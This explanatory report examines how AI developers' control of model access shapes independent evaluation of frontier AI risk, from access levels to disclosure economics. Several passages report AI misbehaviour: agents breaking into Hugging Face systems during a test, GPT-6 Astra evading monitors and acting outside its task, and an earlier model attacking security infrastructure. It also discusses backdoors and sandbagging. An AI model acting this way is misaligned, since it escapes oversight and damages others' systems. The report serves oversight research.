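# Developer control of access to AI models and the independent evidence of risk that depends on it

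## What evidence about AI risk exists, and who holds it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them. These companies, called developers, also decide who may use the models and who may examine them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort AI risks into deliberate misuse (such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon), unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. Evidence about these risks can come from tests, logs, complaints or records of how a model was developed, and most often it comes from inside the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective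 Independent Verification Organizations*, separate upstream information, about how a developer built a model, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. The developer holds the upstream information, while downstream information is scattered between the developer and the organisations that deploy the model, and often nobody collects it.

### From training to release

Evidence about AI risk arises at each stage of a model's life, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. The stages overlap in practice (some staff use a model while others are still testing it), but each produces a different kind of record.

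The first records come from training, in which a developer trains a model on a very large amount of data, then improves it by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a grading process scores the attempts. This leaves behind the data, the source code, the grading rules, the checkpoints (saved copies of the model at successive points) and transcripts of what the model did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. With these records, an investigator could look for when an unwanted behavior appeared and what training was rewarding at the time. The public gets much less. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers the data in one sentence, which states that OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

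Outsiders sometimes learn of a decision about training but don't see the records behind it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company afterwards paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI held back some larger training runs until 28 August.

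Internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model, for instance as a coding agent, comes next or at the same time. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm at this stage even if the company never releases it. Before using Astra internally, OpenAI required it to pass an evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. A period of restricted use followed. Monitoring software checked everything Astra did with tools and could page someone who could stop it. Internal deployment therefore produces logs of the company's own agents, alerts, and records of interventions, which together may be the best available evidence of how a model behaves in real work.

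The public received only a summary. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool, and Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement if the monitors work about equally well on both models. How reassuring it is depends on how many flags Sol drew and on what the monitors missed. OpenAI volunteered that Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to.

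Developers' internal records also document incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Outsiders cannot check that figure without OpenAI's records.

Pre-deployment testing strictly means testing by outsiders before release, though the developer's own tests come first and make up most of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the order its member developers usually follow in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams assess what the model can do, then whether the safeguards are good enough, and outside assessors may complement either stage.

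Astra's cybersecurity tests show how much the result depends on the design of the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have contained those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of the company's own risk scale, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and build attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

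OpenAI also tested for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to see whether the model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra take actions outside its task in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the task's limits were explicit. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ, but OpenAI's result alone gives a more favourable picture of Astra than the two together. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

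OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, but limited access to its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Once paying customers have access, outsiders can experiment without asking anyone, within the terms of their accounts. But with an ordinary account, they can learn least about the abilities that led to Astra's Critical rating.

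Use produces a great deal of new evidence: conversations, refused requests, complaints, tasks that OpenAI's monitoring stopped partway. Each customer sees its own share, and the developer is in the best position to see patterns across customers. A hospital or bank that builds on the model has logs of what happened in its own setting and rarely has the upstream information needed to explain them. Even a public auditor can get stuck in this gap. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data, and later audits suffered for it. (This was a government benefits system, a long way from a frontier model.)

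### The parties

Developers have reasons for keeping evidence private. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list several in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*: leaks of trade secrets, theft of the model, misuse of versions without safeguards, and the staff time that outside testing takes. They think technical and legal protections can probably contain these dangers. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, also accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential.

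Government institutes test models with public money and technical staff. The two most important are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Both institutes belong to an international network. Its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), lists ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

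Neither institute is a regulator, and each works by agreement with the companies. In one example from the first week of September 2026, AISI had tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, which came out two days before Astra, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

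Private evaluators are organisations outside the developers that test models or examine safety practices. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are often named. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Some specialise, such as SecureBio, which assesses what models can do in biology. Larger commercial firms have begun to enter the field, and in September 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

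Academic researchers can do the same work, usually with less to work on. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found, most outside assessors had only the access that any ordinary user has, and a select few got in earlier or deeper. (Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know the problem at first hand and have a stake in its solution.)

Unlike everyone else on this list, regulators and law officers can use legal powers, though their powers over frontier models are recent and patchy. Illinois, for example, has passed a law that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028.

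### What makes evidence independent

Evidence about a developer's models is independent if the developer does not control the questions, methods, conclusions or publication. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, in which "independent" often means only that the evaluator is a separate organisation. A developer can influence a separate organisation in several ways, and an arrangement that prevents one of them may still allow the others.

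A company that chooses its own evaluator can pick a friendly one, or decline to invite back one that caused trouble. OpenAI selected Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of the outside assessments it announced in November 2026. The power to dismiss an evaluator matters as much as the power to appoint one. The paper *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to judge companies' answers about who controls frontier AI, and makes that body's independence depend on who can remove its members and who pays them.

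AI companies can pay evaluators in forms other than money. METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that getting access to unreleased models and some free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, NPR reports. Accenture's position is more conventional, since it also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to other firms.

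A developer can shape a study by limiting the evaluator's time, even if the evaluator designs every question. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit, then received four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

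*Who controls publication?* A developer may have editorial control, which is the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes, or a narrower right to redact specified confidential details. Some evaluators post their full reports on their own websites. Other findings reach the public only as a few lines in a system card written by the developer.

Suppose a developer invites a university laboratory to test whether its new model helps untrained people plan a dangerous chemistry experiment. A charitable foundation pays for the study, and the laboratory designs it and scores the results without interference, but the contract requires the developer's approval before the paper is published. The study is independent in its funding and method, but not in the choice of laboratory, which the developer made, or in publication, which the developer controls. If the study finds that the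 model helps untrained people a great deal, the developer can keep that result from the public, despite the outside funding and sound design.

The four questions are about control, not accuracy. An independent study can be careless, and a developer's own finding can be both correct and against its interest, as OpenAI's report that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors appears to be. Independence also doesn't guarantee an evaluator access to a model. AISI is a publicly funded public body, but it still needed Anthropic's consent to examine Mythos 5.1 before release. How much an evaluator can learn also depends on its level of access, which ranges from typing questions into a finished product to inspecting the model's internal workings.

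### Evidence-first policy

Evidence-first policy is the view that AI regulation should be based on credible evidence of risk and proportionate to that evidence. Strong evidence of a serious danger would justify strict rules, while weak evidence would justify lighter ones, or more research before any. Both needless rules and missing ones can do harm, and supporters look to evidence to help governments avoid both. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a proposal by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and others, sets out this view. In a passage that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy quotes, they write that people still understand very little about how AI models work or what harm they might do to society.

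A government that follows an evidence-first policy needs evidence, and the companies it would regulate hold much of the evidence about frontier models. Can evidence-first policy work under that condition?

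## What outsiders can establish at each level of access

A developer that calls its model safe may mean that the model cannot do something dangerous, that it can but refuses, or that the company would notice the misuse and stop it. An outsider needs different access to check each claim. Researchers usually divide access to the model itself into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and treat access to the documents, data and people around the model separately. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early and detailed case for going beyond black-box access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had little more than black-box access.

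### Black-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to the model and study the outputs. Anyone with a paid account has this access, and so does an evaluator with a private connection to an unreleased model.

Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something. If the model writes an exploit that breaks into a test server, nobody has to look inside the model to confirm that it can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit on similar grounds, because tests run on the actual system give concrete evidence of how it behaves.

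Black-box access also works well for questions about average outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) and had an automated auditor estimate the gap in how each one treated two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large auditor, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

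Google claimed much more broadly in 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is plausible for measuring a fairness gap, but it does not hold for finding out whether any untested input causes a failure.

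Evaluators with black-box access, who can only query a model, cannot test every possible input, so without further assumptions they cannot guarantee that a failure is absent. The clearest case is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. If a model writes sound code unless the request contains a particular phrase, an evaluator who doesn't know the phrase could test the model for a year without finding the flaw. Black-box access also doesn't show whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked the answer. If only the filter blocked it, the model would answer an attacker who got round the filter.

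### Grey-box and white-box access

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, or altered versions of the model. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and ends with a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A grey-box evaluator might see those probabilities, or some of the intermediate numbers, called activations. The probabilities help evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 100 answers will almost certainly miss it, but one who knows which answer to look for can use the probabilities to see how likely it is.

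White-box access gives the evaluator the whole model, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The evaluator can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use that to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model whose weights they had, then trying them on the closed models.

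Access to a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a failure is *absent*. For example, a black-box evaluator testing for sycophancy, the tendency to pander to the user's views, can only collect conversations and look for pandering. An evaluator with access to the internals can check whether the model's activations carry any trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal. If they carry none, the model can't be pandering to those views. This is stronger evidence than many conversations without pandering, though it depends on the search for traces being good enough. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers backdoors and hidden loyalties, reports that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, but that a comprehensive audit of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a great deal of computing power.

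How much does a look inside add in practice? Goyal and colleagues ran two more experiments that bear on this. In one, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than a coin toss, however many queries it made. It improved once it could see the model's raw scores, and again with the hidden layers. (These were small classifiers, so the result is suggestive at best for a frontier model.)

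The other experiment tested lie detection on four open language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A detector's score was the chance that it ranked a random lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. They averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. Access to more layers barely raised the average.

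The researchers then tested the same detectors on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies, deeper access to the model made detection worse. The lies in the training data were ones the model had been prompted to tell. Safety evaluators mostly care about lies that nobody asked for, and a high score on prompted lies is weak evidence about those.

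Researchers define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only versions and raw chains of thought as black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues put the chain of thought under grey-box access and helpful-only versions in a separate category outside black-, grey- and white-box access. Two evaluators who both report "black-box access" may therefore have had very different access, so readers need a list of what each evaluator could use.

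### Information around the model

Some safety claims are about what the company did, such as testing the model before its staff started using it or following its own rule for release. Outsiders cannot check these claims by querying the model.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to material such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add decision logs, incident reports, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. An evaluator who reads a release checklist and then talks to the people who filled it in can find out whether practice matched policy. An evaluator with access to training data can find problems at their source. Researchers who examined widely used open datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, but only the developer can check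 a closed dataset in this way.

Outsiders can establish more with both documents and access to the model than with either alone. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to queries did not. They also describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where the investigators could not query the main model involved and so could not test their account of its behaviour on the model itself.

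Records cannot establish what a model is able to do, and an evaluator may not know which records are missing. Brundage and colleagues build this into four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4:

- AAL-1 takes a few weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of the model and a small amount of private information. It can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.
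- AAL-2 takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and interviews across several teams. It can catch cherry-picked results, but not a training run that the company never mentioned.
- AAL-3 lasts for years, with white-box access and the authority to examine anything. It can catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs.
- AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate deception by a company with ample resources, and includes inspection of the computing hardware.

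In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, but called these estimates very uncertain.

### Versions, reasoning, retraining, logs and time

A helpful-only model lacks trained refusals, so it attempts whatever the evaluator asks. Testing one helps the evaluator distinguish inability from unwillingness, and gives a better idea of what could happen if someone broke the safeguards or stole the model. It reveals little about how often the released product would help a criminal, so a full assessment also requires testing that product with its safeguards on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by METR and SecureBio as examples of access to helpful-only models.

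The raw chain of thought can show why a model failed, such as whether it lacked the knowledge or worked out the answer and decided to withhold it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that outsiders need the raw text to reproduce a developer's claims about how well it can monitor its models. But the text is useful only if it reflects the reasoning the model relies on, and that is becoming less certain. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, and a much larger set of tasks that Astra can do without writing one. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to see details of the model's architecture too, so that they can check whether it reasons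 in ways the text doesn't show.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Evaluators use it to look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely. If customers can fine-tune a model, or its weights might leak, fine-tuning it directly tests a realistic danger. The evaluator must check that the extra training uncovered the ability instead of teaching it.

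A developer can log tests that run on its servers. The logs help to catch evaluators who misuse the model, but they also give the developer the test questions. A later model trained on those questions would score better without being any safer. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. The researchers recommend test environments that the developer cannot watch.

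Time limits matter as much as any of this. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try the obvious prompts. Designing a new test, building the software that lets a model use tools properly, and repeating a run that went wrong all take longer. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators lose some of that time to connection faults that appear only after hours of testing, or to strict limits on the number of queries. Sometimes the developer updates the model mid-evaluation, which can make the earlier results worthless. Over a longer test of 20 business days, the model may change so much that the evaluator tests a version the developer never releases.

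### How thin access produces false negatives

A false negative is a test result that misses a dangerous ability. Suppose a model fails all 10 independent attempts to break into a test server. How good at the task might it still be?

If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the evaluator looks for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Higher success rates would make such a run of failures too unlikely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

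upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 10 attempts, the bound is about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all 10 attempts in about one evaluation in 18. The bound falls to 5.8% with 50 attempts and to 1% with 300.

A 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit worked. Such an attacker needs only one success, and 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one.

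The larger problem is that p, the success rate, depends on the prompt, tools and safeguards as well as the model. Suppose the 300 failures came from the ordinary version with one prompt and basic tools. The evaluator then gets the helpful-only version and two more weeks, and builds software that lets the model run its code, read the error messages and try again. The model now succeeds in 60 of 300 attempts, or 20%. The earlier bound of 1% was correct for the original setup but did not apply to the new one. If the evaluator had run 3,000 attempts with the original setup and all had failed, the bound would have fallen to 0.1% and the result would have looked more reassuring, even though the model's ability was the same.

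A larger sample does not help if the model is sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test, since all the attempts then fail for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues cite work on open models in which white-box methods helped to uncover possible sandbagging. They also note that limited access can lead evaluators to overstate a danger if they have no time to repeat a test. Developers have their own reason to want such overstatements corrected before publication.

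### Access under the EU Code and in practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It does not specify what access is appropriate for each kind of test, but it refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match a level of access to each of these three terms.

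| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, earlier checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
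| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, output probabilities, responses of the safety filters | AL1 plus tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | The state of the art |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom forms of fine-tuning, full access to the safety filters | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

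They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. This is their own reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently.

In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers. Companies had already granted parts of it, such as fine-tuning and output probabilities, on different occasions. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Practice often fell short even of AL1, since a week of testing is a quarter of the minimum time AL1 requires.

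Brundage and colleagues describe a similar situation at the end of 2025. Pre-release access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Apart from a few arrangements with government institutes, the deepest access they knew of consisted of queries, a chain of thought, helpful-only versions, some private documents, a single staff interview and the company's private assurances on specific points. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but did not share those results.

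By September 2026, evaluators had tested some developers' most advanced internal models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that most outside evaluations still consisted of querying a copy of the model, without seeing the live systems in which the developer's staff use it. Embedded assessments aim to let evaluators see those systems.

### Why developers limit access, and what might protect them

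A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no one can take the copy back. Even without the weights, researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. A competitor can use the responses to ordinary queries to train a cheaper imitation, and raw chains of thought are especially useful for this. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Training data and user logs may contain personal information.

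Test transcripts may contain information that nobody should publish, such as details about pathogens from a biology test. Testing also demands staff time, often in the busy weeks before a release.

Much of the danger to a model's weights comes from copying, but most white-box methods don't require the evaluator to have a copy. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the evaluator sends programs to the developer's servers, where they run on the full model and return only the results. This permits gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and study of the activations. A clever evaluator could still reconstruct part of the weights from some results. Casper and colleagues regard designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open problem, and they suggest a process for judging disputed requests.

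A simpler option is a secure room at the developer's premises, where an evaluator can work with the model directly on a supervised machine, under a confidentiality agreement like the one employees sign. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without outside legal backing, such agreements would bind visitors as tightly as staff. But they note that developers constantly hire researchers from one another, so employees may be the greater risk to trade secrets.

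Evaluators can tighten their own security too. METR said in February 2026 that it gives each unreleased model a codename, shows transcripts only to the people working on that evaluation, and restricts logins to approved devices. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which is based on an audit of how an organisation's security controls are designed at one point in time, not how well they work over a period. METR's staff may not comment on a developer on the basis of private information, so some of what they learn cannot inform public debate.

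Charnock and colleagues suggest several measures that require no new technology. To handle hazardous results, they suggest redacting details that the findings don't depend on and keeping the full reports with evaluators who have strong security. To save staff time, they suggest a single contact person and standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation.

Privacy-preserving testing can use a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer in which a test can run without the evaluator seeing the weights or the developer seeing or logging the questions. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that these tools still needed to become more efficient for very large calculations and easier to use. Brundage and colleagues report that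 the nonprofit OpenMined had tried enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

A developer can sometimes protect its secrets by offering evaluators more queries instead of access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues think evaluators and companies could negotiate such trades across access, data and computing power. Their fairness experiment supports this for questions about average outputs. Charnock and colleagues are probably right that nothing can replace access to the internals when evaluators are looking for a backdoor, because extra queries help only if one of them happens to contain the trigger.

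## What can be inferred when a company chooses what to disclose

A developer that gives outsiders little access may still publish test results, but it chooses which ones. If a system card has figures for cyberattacks and none for biological weapons, the developer may not have run a biology test, or it may have run one and disliked the result. Economists have studied this kind of nondisclosure since about 1980, mostly with sellers and investors in mind. They found that what outsiders can infer from it depends heavily on whether they know the evidence exists.

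### Why silence can give a company away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), the economist Sanford Grossman describes a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, but the buyer doesn't. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but cannot lie. If he keeps quiet, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, for the same reason. The seller therefore does best to give the true number.

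The same reasoning works for a company that has measured the risk of its product on a scale from 0 to 100, where every score is equally likely beforehand. The company wants the regulator's estimate to be low. If all companies kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average, 50, and every company with a score below 50 would gain by publishing. Once those companies publish, the silent ones have scores between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so companies between 50 and 75 publish too. The average for the rest rises to 87.5, then to 93.75. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

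Milgrom proved a version of this result for what he called persuasion games in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). One of his examples is a regulated firm facing a regulator. The regulator assumes that the firm withholds only very unfavourable information, so the firm can do no better than disclose everything.

The simple form of the argument rests on several assumptions:

- The company has the evidence, and everyone knows that it does.
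- The company cannot lie, because others can check what it publishes or because lying brings heavy penalties.
- Publishing and checking cost nothing.
- Outsiders know what to ask about.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good and which are bad.
- Outsiders draw the sceptical conclusion and act on it.

Grossman concluded that governments have no need to require disclosure if it costs nothing, but he told readers to view this conclusion with "extreme caution" because his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. He also conceded that a disclosure law seems useful when buyers have no idea what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. He worried that a very broad law would lead sellers who feared lawsuits to disclose so much that buyers could no longer find what mattered.

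The drawbacks of publishing matter for AI because developers have real reasons to keep some results private, such as trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Lecture notes by Kevin Smith of Stanford University, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, set out the standard treatment. Suppose publishing harms a company as much as a 10-point increase in its estimated risk would. Companies with scores above 80 then keep quiet, and the regulator treats a silent company as a 90. A company at exactly 80 is indifferent, because publishing is equivalent to a score of 80 plus 10, and silence also gives it a 90. A company's silence can therefore be bad news even if it has a genuine commercial reason for it, because a company with a good result would have published despite the harm.

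This inference is weaker if disclosure costs vary and only the company knows its own. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study that case in *Random Disclosure Costs*. They find that companies disclose more when costs and other obstacles are lower, or when outsiders are more uncertain about the result. They also find that full disclosure can still occur despite these costs, especially when extreme results are fairly likely.

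### When outsiders don't know whether the company has tested

Milgrom assumed that the regulator could tell when the firm was withholding something. He mentioned the case where outsiders don't know how much evidence there is, but did not pursue it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the company's future earnings. One of his answers was that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it. A company can show a regulator a test result but can't easily show that it never ran a test, so a company with a bad result can pass for one with no result.

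In an example on the same scale from 0 to 100, the regulator knows only that there is a 75% chance that a company has tested. Untested companies have an average risk of 50. If the regulator assumed that silent companies also had an average risk of 50, tested companies would hide every score above 50. The silent group would then contain untested companies and tested companies with high scores, and its average risk would be 65. Once the regulator assumed 65, tested companies with scores between 50 and 65 would prefer to publish. The average for the silent group would then rise to about 66.6 and eventually settle at 66.7.

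To find the threshold for any probability p that the company has tested, let T be the score above which a tested company keeps quiet. A company at exactly T gains nothing either way, so T must equal the regulator's estimate when the company is silent. That estimate is an average over the untested companies, a share 1 − p of the total, and the companies that are hiding a result, a share p(1 − T/100). The hidden scores average (T + 100)/2. This gives

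T = [50(1 − p) + p(1 − T/100)(T + 100)/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − T/100)],

which simplifies to pT²/100 − 2T + 100 = 0. The solution between 0 and 100 is

T = 100 × (1 − √(1 − p))/p.

| Chance that the company has tested | Hides scores above | Average hidden score | Share of tested companies that hide their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.6 | 79.3 | 41% |
| 75% | 66.7 | 83.3 | 33% |
| 96% | 83.3 | 91.7 | 17% |
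| 99% | 90.9 | 95.5 | 9% |

If each company has a 75% chance of having run a test, half of all companies are silent, and half of those are hiding a score. The regulator's estimate of 66.7 is the correct average risk for the silent group, but it overestimates the risk of untested companies, which averages 50, and underestimates the risk of companies hiding a score, which averages 83.3. Even when the regulator is 99% sure that a test took place, the company still hides roughly the worst tenth of possible results, which are the ones a safety regulator most needs to see.

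The example also assumes a regulator clever enough to learn from a company's silence. If the regulator kept its estimate at 50 when a company disclosed nothing, companies could hide the worse half of their results indefinitely.

### Making it known that a test took place

When a company is more likely to have evidence (a higher p), the regulator thinks worse of its silence and the company hides less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove the first effect, for any given threshold, in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*. In a later model by Dye, investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that the firm withholds less when they are more likely to find out.

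Suppose 75 of 100 companies have tested their models. If outsiders cannot tell which companies have tested, 25 of those 75 hide their scores. If a public register lists the companies that have tested, but not their results, each of the 75 is in the position of Grossman's apple seller, and all but the very worst will choose to publish. The regulator can also stop penalising the 25 companies that have not tested and so have no scores to hide.

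Developers could get part of this effect by announcing their tests before running them. An outside evaluator could help by confirming that it had tested an AI model, even if its contract prevented it from publishing the findings. Either step would help only if the announcement were specific, because a statement like "we tested for cyber risk" would still let a developer hide one of several tests.

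### What the theory leaves out

Dye's model leaves to chance whether a company has a test result, but a real company decides whether to test, and the register changes that decision. In the example with a 75% chance of testing, a company that tests without the register publishes its good scores and hides its bad ones, so it can expect the regulator's estimate to average 44.4. An untested company gets 66.7, which is worse for it, so it has a reason to test. With the register, a tested company reveals everything and can expect 50 on average. An untested company also gets 50, because the regulator knows it has no result to hide. If the test costs any money, the company is then better off not testing.

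*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) analyses a company that chooses whether to gather evidence. In its worked example, the company gathers it only if information is cheap and the cost of certifying a result is fairly small, but not too small. The lower limit probably has the same explanation as the register problem, since a company that will end up revealing everything has little to gain from finding out. A register wouldn't end testing, because developers have other reasons to test, such as improving the product. But it could discourage tests meant mainly to find dangers, unless a law required them or regulators treated an untested AI model as worse than average.

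A company can also choose a weak test and report the result truthfully. Grossman's buyer assumes the worst that a statement allows, but a reader who doesn't know that the developer could have used better prompts or tools has no reason to be that sceptical.

A company may have many results to choose from. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports only the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader can sensibly treat a long system card the same way if they know roughly how many tests the developer ran. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) discusses an example in which investors don't know how far back a trading record goes, so its owner can present a shorter record and leave out the bad returns. A developer could similarly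 run a test ten times and report only three of the runs.

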